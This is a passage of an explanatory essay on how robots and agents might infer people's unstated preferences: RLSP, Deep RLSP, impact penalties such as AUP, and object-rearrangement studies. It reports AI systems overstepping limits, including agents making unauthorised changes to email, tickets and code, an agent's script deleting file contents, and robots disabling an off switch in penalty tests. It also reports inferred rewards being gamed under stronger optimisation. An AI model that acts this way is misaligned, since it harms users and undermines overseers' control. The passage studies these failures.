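Here λ sets how much weight the stated reward gets, and Shah and colleagues tune it for their experiments. The two rewards tend to conflict because the inferred one usually favours leaving things as they are, while Alice's instruction is probably to change something. The inferred reward favours the present state because it is derived by assuming that Alice's choices led to that state.

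They also tried centring the prior for w on the stated reward, which seems more principled. This worked about equally well, but it means expecting Alice's own past goals to resemble her instruction, even though the two tend to conflict.

It might be better to separate what Alice was doing from what she was preserving. If she was on her way to the black door, the robot has no reason to go there, but it should still avoid the vase. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest looking at several people with different tasks, or at one person whose tasks change. Anything preserved across all the tasks is probably not part of any one of them. RLSP doesn't make this separation.

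### Where did Alice start?

RLSP needs an assumption about the state of the room T steps ago, because the same present can result from quite different pasts. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, Alice walks out of San Francisco airport, and the flight she must have taken depends on whether she started in New York or Tokyo.

Shah and colleagues compared two assumptions about the starting state in small gridworlds, including Alice's room. In one version the robot knew the true starting state, and in the other it treated all possible starting states as equally likely (a uniform prior). With the uniform prior, the robot inferred a smaller penalty for broken vases but still walked round the vase. The penalty was smaller because this prior includes pasts in which Alice was never near the vase and had no chance to break it.

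The uniform prior over starting points corrected an error about carpets. When the robot was given Alice's starting point, only a few short routes fitted the evidence, and most of them crossed carpet, so it inferred that she liked carpets slightly. When she could have started in many places, many of the possible routes missed the carpet, and the robot inferred a reward weight for carpets of nearly zero.

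The robot's prior over Alice's starting point made the biggest difference in a room where the vase was far from her route but directly on the robot's. A robot that knew where she had started inferred almost nothing about the vase and walked through it. With a uniform prior, the robot considered that she might have started at the purple door and headed for the black one. Her shortest route would have gone through the vase, so the fact that it was intact was evidence that she wanted to keep it that way, and the robot avoided it.

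The trip example shows why uncertainty can have both effects. Suppose the vase has survived ten trips, and the robot thinks there is an even chance that none of Alice's routes went near it. The probability that she is careful is then about 0.61, well below the 0.998 if the robot knew she passed the vase every time, but above the 0.5 if it knew she never did.

Shah and colleagues see the result with the distant vase as a benefit of considering more varied pasts, which keeps RLSP from fitting a few trajectories too closely. That describes the behavior fairly, but the robot did the right thing because of pasts that hadn't happened. Alice had actually started elsewhere, so the intact vase was almost no evidence of her wishes. If she hadn't cared about it, the robot would have reasoned in the same way and made a needless detour. A vague prior may still be the better choice when breaking a vase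 would be worse than taking a few extra steps.

The uniform prior also worked for tasks. In one environment, Alice's basket holds two apples and the robot has to infer that she wants more. If the robot knows that the basket started empty, it can infer that she picked both. Under a uniform prior, the basket may have started with one or two apples, so the robot infers a smaller weight on apples, but it still harvests them. Shah and colleagues conclude that the prior over starting states doesn't need to be chosen very carefully, though they say this may be specific to their gridworlds.

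### How long has Alice been there?

The choice of T matters more. Shah and colleagues varied T, the number of steps RLSP assumed Alice had taken, and measured how much true reward the robot then earned. They used the uniform prior because a known starting state often lets the robot rule out a wrong T. For example, if Alice is ten steps from where she started, she can't have taken only five.

When T was too small, performance fell because one or two actions could serve many different goals and so gave weak evidence. In the trip example, a vase surviving a single trip raises the probability of "careful" only from 0.5 to 0.66.

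When T was too large, RLSP still identified what the robot should avoid, because a vase that seems to have survived 100 steps is stronger evidence of care than one that seems to have survived ten. Overestimating T is therefore a fairly safe error, though it can make the robot overconfident.

For tasks, overestimating T is more harmful. Suppose an Alice who wants apples picks one on 30 percent of steps and an indifferent Alice on 5 percent. If she has picked two in five steps, the probability that she wants them is 0.94, starting from even odds. If the robot assumes she took 20 steps to pick the same two apples, that probability drops to 0.13, because someone who wanted apples would probably have picked more by then. In Shah and colleagues' apple environment, performance likewise worsened as the assumed T grew.

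In the battery environment, a toy train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery, and the present state implies that Alice inserted one two steps ago. If she has been there for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to do so. No reward explains that delay well, so RLSP learned less, but performance fell only to about what the robot would have achieved with the stated reward alone.

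Shah and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation, while Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, call RLSP highly sensitive to T. Both descriptions fit the results. A robot that uses RLSP only to learn what to leave alone can tolerate an overestimate of T, but a robot that uses it to find jobs to do needs an accurate estimate of how long people have been working on them.

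In RLSP, T is also Alice's planning horizon, so she acts as if nothing matters after the robot is switched on. In the three-trip example with w = −1, if the vase is still intact, she walks through its spot with a probability of 11 percent on the first trip, 17 percent on the second and 27 percent on the third, because less time remains in which a broken vase would matter to her. Real people don't become careless just before a robot arrives. The assumption also makes the robot treat unfinished work as finished. If it is switched on while Alice is carrying in her shopping, it may infer that she likes to keep bags in the hall.

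Chandra and colleagues drop both parts of this assumption. Their method adds up possible pasts of every length and allows for the person being seen partway through a journey. It treats every moment of the journey as equally likely to be the one observed, so any particular step is half as likely to be seen on a 20-step path as on a 10-step path. The method starts at the observed state and works backwards, which avoids simulating paths that never pass through that state. This technique comes from computer graphics, where programs trace light from the camera back to the lamps. On a seven-by-seven grid, an earlier method that simulated people forwards needed more than 300,000 paths per goal, while this one gave comparable results with ten.

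The model's answers also correlated strongly with the judgments of 200 participants across two grid tasks and a task with letter blocks. In the blocks task, a person who is spelling a word has to leave when a fire alarm goes off, and the observer guesses which word it was and which blocks the person had touched. But the person in each task has a single goal from a short list, such as one of three gems, and the method calculates a probability for every goal on the list. It can infer where someone was going when the observer looked in, but not that she was avoiding a vase on the way, because that isn't on the list.

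## Is this better than a rule against changing things?

RLSP needs a model of Alice, a model of how her house works and a sensible list of features. A robot could manage without the model of Alice if it simply did its job and otherwise changed as little as possible. An *impact penalty* builds that rule into the reward function:

reward = stated reward − μ × impact

Here μ sets how heavily the robot is penalized for changing things. The penalty doesn't depend on guessing what anyone wants, but it can still allow necessary damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. A robot crossing a room can avoid a vase by taking a few more steps, so a modest penalty is enough to protect the vase. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and it will do so as long as the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

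### Three measures of impact

The simplest measure is how far the features have moved from their initial values:

impact = ‖f(s) − f(s₀)‖

This *deviation penalty* applies to every change in a feature, whatever caused it. If the position of a clock's hands is a feature, the robot has a reason to stop the clock.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, measures which possibilities the robot has closed off:

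impact = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0), summed over all N states x

R(s, x) is how easily the robot can get from state s to state x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't. The *baseline* s′ is the state the robot compares with, such as the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing. A room with ten places to stand and one vase has 20 states, because the vase can be intact or broken. Breaking the vase puts the ten states with an intact vase out of reach, so the impact is 0.5. Moving a chair has no impact if the robot can move it back.

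With two vases there are 40 states. Breaking one vase has an impact of 0.5 and breaking both has an impact of 0.75. Each further vase adds half as much as the last, so the tenth adds about 0.001. This still improves on an older measure that depended only on whether the robot could get back to the baseline, and gave the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. But the scale is odd, and it doesn't account for some vases being more valuable than others.

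Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the robot a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

impact = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could still expect under auxiliary reward i if it took action a now, and "nothing" means standing still. Suppose one auxiliary reward is for an intact vase and another is for being near the window, and a robot that stands still could earn 10 from the first and 8 from the second. If it breaks the vase, the first falls to 0 and the impact is 10/18, or 0.56. If it instead steps away from the window and the second falls to 7.9, the impact is 0.006.

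The auxiliary rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues made each one by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1, and found that five were enough to make the robot careful. They think this works because the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others, so damage that makes the unknown true goal harder to achieve will probably do the same to some of the random ones.

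AUP penalises gains as well as losses. A robot that is about to be switched off could do better at almost any goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage the robot from making improvements people want.

### What would have happened otherwise?

The baseline matters as much as the measure. If the robot compares the present with the room as it was on arrival, it has an incentive to prevent other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a robot crossing a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

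Comparing with a world in which the robot never acted removes that incentive but gives the robot a reason to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on, because it would have broken if the robot had never acted. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. With this baseline and a model for looking several steps ahead, AUP passed all five of their small tests. Relative reachability with the older, never-acted baseline failed two, by disabling the off switch and by putting the rescued vase back.

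But judging one action at a time can miss delayed damage. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that has to open the front door on its way to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The penalty for opening the door already includes the broken vase, whether or not the robot then closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the robot gains nothing by closing it. The paper recommends comparing with never having acted instead, although that was the baseline in the case of the rescued vase. "Doing nothing" can also be hard to define. For a car on a winding road it means a crash, so spilling coffee on the seats counts as having no impact.

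### Five environments

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with the deviation penalty, relative reachability and following the stated reward alone. They didn't test AUP. In this comparison, they gave RLSP Alice's starting state.

| Environment | What it tests | Stated reward only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Avoiding a side effect | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
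| Toy train | Allowing for things that change by themselves | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apple collection | Taking up an unstated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Batteries, easy | Making a change that the stated reward supports | Passes | Passes if μ is small | Passes if μ is small | Passes |
| Batteries, hard | Making the same change when the stated reward omits it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
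| Far-away vase | Sparing something Alice was never near | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty broke it immediately, because a broken train's location stops changing. RLSP gave no weight to the train's location, since no preference about it would help explain the state of the room.

In the apple environment, the stated reward is zero, so a robot with an impact penalty can't do better than standing still, whatever the value of μ. RLSP passes because it infers the task from the two apples already in the basket.

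In the battery environment, where the train needs a new battery every ten steps, Alice has used one of her two batteries. In the easy version, the stated reward includes the running train, so with a small enough μ the robot uses up a battery despite the penalty. In the hard version, the stated reward covers only the purple door, and lowering μ doesn't help, because it gives the robot less reason to save the battery but no reason to use it. Relative reachability doesn't penalise letting the train stop either, since the train would have stopped if the robot had done nothing. RLSP infers from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wants the train to run.

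The penalties do better than RLSP on the far-away vase. RLSP doesn't learn to protect that vase because Alice's known route never passed it. The penalties don't depend on what she did, so they protect it like any other vase.

Shah and colleagues tuned the trade-off between the stated reward and the rest of the objective for every method. That makes the comparison fair, but it probably makes every method look better than it would in practice, because someone installing a robot at home wouldn't know the true reward to tune against. Krakovna and colleagues did much the same in 2018, trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that scored best on a measure hidden from the robot. Turner and colleagues suggest a more practical method: start with a high μ and lower it until the robot begins to do its job. With AUP, a robot whose reward for reaching the goal is 1 never finishes if μ is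 above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the impact is exactly 1 and finishing is worth 1 − μ.

The five environments are also small, and RLSP's designers chose them to show its properties. RLSP would probably do badly on the maps used to test the penalties, because a programmer laid out those maps and nobody has lived in them. Krakovna and colleagues expected RLSP to interfere in changing environments, since it treats the initial state as already arranged to suit people. The toy train is evidence against this, at least when the robot knows that trains move by themselves. The worry is more serious when a person is about to make the change. If RLSP assumes that Alice has finished acting, it could mistake a dish she is about to eat for one she has been careful not to eat.

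### When the two rewards conflict

The reward that RLSP infers tends to penalize the change Alice has asked for. When it is added to λ times the stated reward, sometimes no value of λ gives the right behavior.

In the ten-step example from the beginning, the direct route spends seven steps at the purple door and leaves the vase broken for nine steps, while the detour spends five steps at the purple door. If the robot starts at the black door, where Alice was standing when she finished, it infers a weight of +0.5 per step on being at the black door and −0.2 per step on a broken vase. The penalty for the vase is small because Alice rarely passed the vase.

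| Plan | Combined reward |
|---|---|
| Stay at the black door | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| Take the detour | 5λ |
| Go straight through the vase | 7λ − 1.8 |

The detour is better than staying only if λ is above 1, and better than the direct route only if λ is below 0.9. No λ meets both conditions, so the robot either stays and ignores Alice's instruction or takes the direct route and breaks her vase.

The remedy Shah and colleagues propose is to separate Alice's own task from the background conditions she was preserving. The robot would then drop the weights for her task:

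w for planning = w for background conditions + λ × w stated by Alice

In the example, the black door was part of Alice's task and is left out, so any positive λ below 0.9 makes the robot take the detour. Until someone works out how to separate what belonged to the task from what didn't, adding the two rewards has one practical advantage over centring the prior on the stated reward, because it works even if the two rewards use different features.

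Shah and colleagues also suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask. Here it could ask whether anyone has to stay at the black door, which she could answer immediately. Asking seems best for a few large conflicts, but not for every object in the house.

### Should the robot pick apples?

RLSP's behavior with the apples and in the hard battery case counts as a success only if people want robots to perform tasks the robots have inferred. Shah and colleagues are not sure people want this, because the robot might do the inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

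The form of the reward is also a problem, because a positive weight on each apple in the basket means that more apples are always better. The robot would strip the trees even if Alice had wanted only two for a pie. RLSP also inferred a false preference in the battery environment. Running the train uses up a battery, so the algorithm could hardly distinguish a liking for running trains from a dislike of batteries, and it inferred both. A robot that acted on the dislike would have a reason to get rid of Alice's spares. When RLSP wrongly infers that Alice wants something left alone, the robot usually just takes an unnecessary detour, but a wrongly inferred task can lead it to make changes she would have to undo.

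Office software already has this problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In one kind of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and there is a linked internal ticket the user hasn't mentioned. Some models also commented on the ticket. Models made unauthorised changes 11.0 percent of the time in tasks of this type, where extra help looks reasonable. A good human assistant might have commented too, and the benchmark deliberately defines what the user has authorised narrowly. But an assistant who has worked at the company for years has better grounds for guessing what the user wants than a program that has just read the inbox.

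A robot that never takes the initiative isn't safe either, because some things stay as they are only if somebody maintains them. If Alice cares about the train running, a robot that does nothing will let it stop. A sensible compromise is for the robot to respect inferred limits without asking, but offer to do inferred tasks before starting them. Alice can then agree to the apples once and say how many she wants.

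### Larger tests since 2019

*SafeLife* is a set of computer-generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with only one auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration. It measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells that the agent's stated reward ignored.

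On the easiest building task, AUP caused 28 percent as many side effects as a standard learning agent. On a task where cells appeared at random, it caused 39 percent as many and earned 11 percent more reward. It did less well on other tasks, removing only a quarter of the side effects on one about clearing cells. A simple deviation penalty protected the green cells much better there, because nothing in that world changed by itself. Where cells appeared at random, the deviation penalty made the agent wander and usually earn no reward. The same weakness led to the broken toy train. With a large enough μ, the AUP agent stopped moving.

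More recent work has adapted the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) counts only negative changes, measured against doing nothing at each step. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from any set of overseers, and adjust μ in response to failures to keep the long-run failure rate below a chosen target. This removes the need to tune μ in advance, provided someone detects the failures.

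Tests of side effects in 2026 mostly involve software agents. In one example from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run twice without adding the text twice. The agent's script empties the source file after copying it. The leading agents completed 95 percent of the benchmark's tasks on average, but only 37 percent without causing the harm being tested for. Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from tasks where weaker agents had already caused harm, so these figures don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that unrequested changes were rare in simple business tasks, but predicts that they will matter more in harder ones.

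In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of those that met the user's goal. A policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but also lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points. Raising μ involves the same kind of trade-off.

Spelling out the limits can be very effective. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code the same requests with and without a paragraph saying what it was allowed to touch. It overstepped in 17.1 percent of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. The agent could evidently respect these limits when they were stated, but it didn't reliably infer them.

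### Using both

An impact penalty is better where people have left little evidence of what they care about, as in a new building. It is also better for most computer files, since a file that nobody opens stays intact whether or not anyone values it, and for places the robot understands too poorly to simulate their past. RLSP is better in a lived-in place where the job involves a lot of change, because a penalty there hinders the work and discourages welcome and unwelcome changes alike.

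The two could work together, with the penalty applying by default and evidence from the room justifying exceptions. The penalty would still protect the far-away vase, because nothing suggests that Alice is happy to see it broken. In the hard battery case, the evidence that she uses batteries to keep the train running would lift the penalty on using a battery and give the robot a reason to use one. In theory, this combination would succeed in all five of Shah and colleagues' environments, but they didn't test it.

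One way to build it is to give each state in the relative reachability sum its own weight, learned from human feedback, as Krakovna and colleagues proposed. RLSP could instead infer those weights from the state of the room. Similarly, AUP could base its auxiliary rewards on what the robot has inferred instead of choosing them at random.

The robot would have to distinguish having no evidence about a vase from having evidence that Alice doesn't mind what happens to it. Standard RLSP's single estimate can't do this, but samples from the whole posterior could. If the sampled weights for the vase range from −2 to +2, the robot has no evidence about Alice's preference and should keep the penalty. If the sampled weights for a well-trodden carpet are all close to zero, the robot can safely walk on the carpet.

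## Does learning from the state work outside small gridworlds?

Exact RLSP considers every state the room could be in, so it works only in very small worlds. It also needs someone to supply the features. *Deep RLSP*, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses neural networks to learn the features and to simulate a sample of likely pasts. Deep RLSP doesn't need a list of states, so it can handle simulated robots whose joints move continuously.

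### Simulating backwards

Simulations usually run forwards. A policy picks an action, a model of the environment gives the next state, and the cycle repeats. Deep RLSP learns to reverse both steps. An *inverse policy* infers the action a person has just taken from the state it led to, and an *inverse dynamics model* infers the state in which they took it. The robot alternates between the two to simulate a plausible past, working backwards from the observed state s₀.

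The robot first learns the features and the inverse dynamics, usually from recordings of random behaviour. It then repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy that does well under the current weights w, and an inverse policy to go with it.
2. Simulate T steps backwards from s₀ many times, and average the feature totals.
3. Simulate T steps forwards with the policy, starting from the states that the backward simulations reached, and average those totals too.
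4. Adjust the weights in proportion to the difference:

change in w ∝ feature totals going backwards − feature totals going forwards

Suppose one of the features is forward speed, and the robot sees a single snapshot of an animal running fast. Over ten steps, the speeds in the backward simulations might add up to 45, because an animal moving that fast was probably moving fast a moment earlier. A policy not yet rewarded for speed slows down, so its total might be 15. The difference of 30 raises the weight on speed. Once the policy runs as fast as the backward simulations, the difference is zero and the weight stops changing.

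Lindner and colleagues start with T = 1 and gradually increase it to 10. T no longer has to match the time the person has spent in the environment, which removes a weakness of exact RLSP, but the robot no longer uses what it knows about the state the person started in. In principle, it could then conclude that the room has always been in its present state and nobody did anything. Lindner and colleagues didn't see this happen, but in a home it would make an intact vase useless as evidence.

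### Why the features come first

A single neural network that learned the whole reward from s₀, features included, would probably just reward s₀ itself, because one state isn't enough to tell which of its properties matter. Exact RLSP could do the same without a sensible list of features. Given a snapshot of an animal in mid-stride, the network would reward that exact pose, and the best policy would be to hold it.

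Deep RLSP avoids this by fixing the features before it uses s₀. It gets them from a *variational autoencoder*, a network trained to encode each state as a list of numbers and reconstruct the state from them. In these experiments the list had 30 numbers, so Deep RLSP only had to infer 30 weights from s₀.

Features learned this way depend on what the recordings contain. If no vase ever breaks in them, nothing trains the network to represent broken vases. The inverse dynamics model has the same limitation. When Lindner and colleagues wanted a robot to balance a pendulum, the pendulum fell so quickly under random behaviour that the model never learned what a balanced one looks like. They had to add recordings of an expert policy that could already balance it.

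### Running, hopping and balancing

For each task, Lindner and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward and took one or more states from its behaviour. Deep RLSP inferred a reward from those states alone. The researchers then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored it on the true one. The cheetah and the hopper are simple simulated legged robots, and each score is an average over three training runs.

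| Task | Source policy | Deep RLSP, one state | Deep RLSP, ten states | Resemblance only, one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,466 |
| Cheetah running backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 12,443 |
| Hopper | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,998 | 2,537 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 6 |

Deep RLSP got the cheetah to run forward without a reward function or demonstration. It reached about 35 percent of the source policy's score when it learned from one snapshot, and 52 percent when it learned from ten.

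The last column comes from a much cruder method, which sets the weights equal to the features of the observed state and ignores the past. Given a single state, it beat Deep RLSP on everything except the pendulum, probably because the states record how fast each joint is moving as well as where it is. A single state of a running cheetah robot therefore already includes its speed, and rewarding those features is enough to make the robot run.

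The pendulum results favor simulating the past, but they are fragile. The score of 303 has a standard error of 299 over three runs, which means that one run scored about 900 and the other two scored almost nothing. With ten states, one run was nearly perfect and the other two failed. A standard imitation method scored a perfect 1,000 on the pendulum from a single example, although it also received the action taken and the state that followed. It failed at running forward, scoring −288.

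The hopper's score depends heavily on how the test treats falls. The version in the table subtracts reward for falling but lets the run continue. When a fall ended the run, the source policy scored 3,274, while Deep RLSP scored 68 when given one state, because Deep RLSP's hopper hopped but kept falling forward.

A more interesting test used skills that are hard to describe with a reward function. Another algorithm had produced a cheetah that balances on its front leg while moving slowly forward. From a single state of that behavior, Deep RLSP trained a cheetah to balance on one leg and edge forward in small hops, though it sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. The methods based only on resemblance produced nothing like the original. Lindner and colleagues judged these results by watching videos, because their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

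Learning to jump took about 50 states. A snapshot of a cheetah in midair fits many different jumps. In the balancing snapshot, by contrast, the joints are moving slowly, so the cheetah can't be halfway through a flip.

Lindner and colleagues also found that the rewards inferred for these skills were unreliable when used for longer training. The policies that balanced and jumped came from the limited training Deep RLSP does while inferring the reward. When they trained new policies on the same rewards for much longer, the cheetah that was meant to balance tended to fall over or do forward flips. The inferred reward was good enough to guide limited training, but stronger optimisation led to policies that scored well without balancing.

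### What the robot experiments leave open

Lindner and Shah think the method is unlikely to work as it stands on real robots or in much larger environments, because it needs better features and better inverse models. Small errors in the inverse dynamics model accumulate with each step backwards, and extending the simulated past from 10 steps to 30 made the results worse. The history of a living room covers months, far longer than the moment of a simulated cheetah's stride that 10 steps cover.

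The experiments were also easier than learning in a home would be, because the "person" whose behaviour produced the states and the "robot" that learned from them had the same body. The robot could therefore use the inferred policy directly. A household robot can't copy Alice's movements, so it would have to work out what she was trying to achieve.

The main gap for tacit constraints is that these tasks all test what to do, rather than what to avoid. Lindner and colleagues tested whether Deep RLSP avoids side effects only in the gridworlds that Shah and colleagues had built for RLSP, and only with their built-in features. They turned off feature learning there because a door in a gridworld is just a location, with no properties from which a network could learn that it matters. With the right features supplied, Deep RLSP behaved as RLSP had in all of these gridworlds.

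Those tests do make a good case for simulating the past. The method based on resemblance ignored the vase because its feature counted broken vases, and the room had none, so the weight on them was zero. It would probably have passed if the feature had counted intact vases instead. It also failed with the batteries, because it inferred from the one left that Alice wanted to save them.

### Tidying up from other people's arrangements

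A robot can also learn from a room without simulating the room's past. If it has seen the way many people arrange their things, it can learn which arrangements tend to go together. For example, if people who keep tea beside coffee usually keep rice beside pasta, the robot can use one fact about a kitchen to predict the other.

Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, in *Robot, Organize my Shelves!* (2015), took this approach with *collaborative filtering*, the technique online shops use to recommend products. Their program gives each pair of objects a rating between 0 and 1 for how much a person wants them kept together:

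rating = overall average + adjustment for the pair + adjustment for the person + s·t

Nearly everyone keeps salt with pepper, so that pair gets a large positive adjustment. The last term covers individual taste. It uses two short lists of numbers learned from the available ratings, s for the pair and t for the person. These can capture, for example, that some people group things by shape and others by function. The program then divides the objects among shelves or boxes, keeping as many well-matched pairs together as possible.

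Abdo and colleagues asked 15 people to sort 26 toys into boxes. The program reproduced a person's boxes exactly in 80 percent of trials, but only when it was given that person's choices for 300 of the 325 possible pairs of toys. With 100 pairs, it did so in 55 percent of trials.

More than 1,200 people answered questions about groceries. Given 20 answers from a new person, the program predicted that person's other answers with an F-score of 0.63, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.45 for predicting the average answer for everyone. In tests with a real robot, the shelves matched somebody's arrangement except that two groceries were missing each time. The robot used the groceries still on the shelves as evidence of that person's taste, and it chose the correct shelf for 82 percent of the missing items.

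Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, predict exact positions instead of shelves. Their network, NeatNet, compresses a person's arrangements into a short list of numbers and uses that list to place other objects. They trained it on scenes that 67 people arranged in a simulator and tested it on scenes from eight more people. When they hid one item of a place setting, NeatNet put it within 2.58 cm of its true position on average, compared with 10.40 cm for a method that used the average position across people.

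Almost all of that advantage came from the cup, knife and fork. For the fork, NeatNet's error was 1.18 cm and the average's was 15.06 cm, presumably because left-handed and right-handed people put it on opposite sides of the plate and the average suits neither. NeatNet had separated the two groups without being given any information about handedness. The average was slightly better for the plate, which people put in much the same place.

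### From tidy rules to real people

A robot that arrives in a half-tidied kitchen also has to work out which organizing system its owner uses. Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova (2023), in *ConSOR*, trained a network to infer this from the objects already in containers. A scene could follow any of four schemes, such as grouping similar objects or putting one of each kind in every container. ConSOR completed 98 to 100 percent of new scenes without a mistake, and 91 to 100 percent when the scenes contained kinds of object it had never seen.

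A program had generated those scenes from fixed rules, and real people were much harder to predict. Ramachandruni and Chernova later tested ConSOR on the household arrangements they had collected. It put only 37 percent of objects where the person had put them, and only 31 percent when the furniture was of a type it hadn't trained on. The drop is larger than it looks, because the earlier test counted a scene only if all of it was right, while this one gives credit for each object. Abdo and colleagues' method and NeatNet both scored 28 percent, although NeatNet had little data to learn from in each environment. Ramachandruni and Chernova's own system, which uses a language model, scored 59 percent.

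The task is difficult partly because people don't follow their own rules very strictly. One participant put the peanut butter on different shelves at different times, but wanted it near the bread. When Ramachandruni and Chernova asked other people to judge the systems' arrangements, they tolerated most variations, so an accuracy of 59 percent doesn't mean the owner would object to the other 41 percent.

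*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) raised the score on the same data only slightly, to 61 percent. Its system uses a small model for most decisions and consults a language model when the small one is unsure. The small model alone also reached 59 percent, after learning from just five earlier arrangements, all by the same person. For a robot that stays in one home, a short record of that home may be as useful as general knowledge about others.

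The study also tested whether a robot can tell when to leave an object alone, which matters more for tacit constraints than finding the right shelf does. In rooms with several pieces of furniture, the language-model system recognised only 22 percent of the objects it should have left unplaced. The small model recognised 56 percent, and the combined system 47 percent. The combined system's overall accuracy fell to 39 percent. A language model generated the residents and their habits for this test, so the results may not apply to real people.

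Learning from many homes works only to the extent that people are alike. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025) had 63 people arrange the same objects in a virtual kitchen and living room. Two people's arrangements overlapped by 0.27 on average, where 1 means identical. If both people placed every object, they agreed on roughly four in ten. The share was about half in the kitchen and just over a third in the living room, probably because kitchens have more settled conventions.

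A robot can also learn more about owners from some objects than from others. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) distinguishes objects that most people reliably keep in the same place from objects that move freely from room to room. A robot needs little personal information to find the first kind. An object of the second kind, such as a phone on the sofa, may show only where somebody last used it.

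That example points to the main weakness of the tidying studies as evidence about lived-in rooms, which is that their arrangements came from people who had deliberately placed each object, or from programs imitating such people. In a real home, some objects are just where somebody dropped them. ConSOR, for instance, assumes that the robot already knows which objects are in their proper places. When Collin and Ayub tried scenes with one or two misplaced objects among five or ten, accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points, so a little mess may not matter much.

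### What people infer from traces

People make this kind of inference in rooms far more complicated than a gridworld. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) proposed that they do it by reconstructing what someone must have done to leave the evidence behind. An earlier version, *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, gives the examples of a chewed-up pencil, which suggests that its owner was anxious, and a door left open, which suggests that somebody left in a hurry.

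This is close to RLSP, which also applies Bayes' rule to unseen behaviour. Lopez-Brau and colleagues built a computational model of the idea, and its predictions closely matched people's inferences, as did those of Chandra and colleagues' model.

The reconstruction depends on knowing how objects behave. Suppose people leave a door open 60 percent of the time when they are in a hurry and 10 percent of the time otherwise. Starting from even odds, an open door raises the probability of a hurry to 86 percent. Now suppose the door has a spring that closes it, and it stays open only if someone props it. If people in a hurry prop it 1 percent of the time and others 5 percent, an open door lowers the probability of a hurry from even odds to 17 percent. A robot that had learned only to associate open doors with hurried people would get the second case wrong.

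Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger report in *What happened here?* that children too can use physical knowledge to infer actions from indirect evidence. Lopez-Brau (2023) argues in his doctoral thesis, *The Social Representation of the Physical World*, that reading objects in this way combines specialised abilities for understanding the physical world and for understanding people. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) note in their review, *Traces of Our Past*, that standard theories of social understanding have concentrated on how people interpret one another's appearance and behaviour.

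These studies support RLSP's general approach more than its specific assumptions. A model can correctly predict what people infer from a scene and still be wrong about what happened, because people can misread it. The inferences are also often about a single episode, whereas a robot needs to know what someone wants in general. If Alice left the door open because she was in a hurry, a robot can infer very little from it about whether she likes the door open.

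## Which unstated preferences leave no trace?

A robot could reconstruct everything Alice did in a room and still not learn what she wants, because she might have done the same things with different wishes. This can happen even if the robot's model of how she makes decisions is exactly right. For any two candidate sets of weights, w and w′, Bayes' rule gives

odds of w against w′ after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | w) / P(evidence | w′)

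If the evidence, whether a proxy reward, the state of a room or a demonstration, is equally probable under both candidates, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. So a machine can recover a preference only if holding it would have changed the probability of what the person chose or of the state she left behind.

The strength of a preference can also leave little trace. In the lava example, the designer's choice of the dirt proxy is good evidence that she dislikes grass, but it tells us very little about how strongly she dislikes it.

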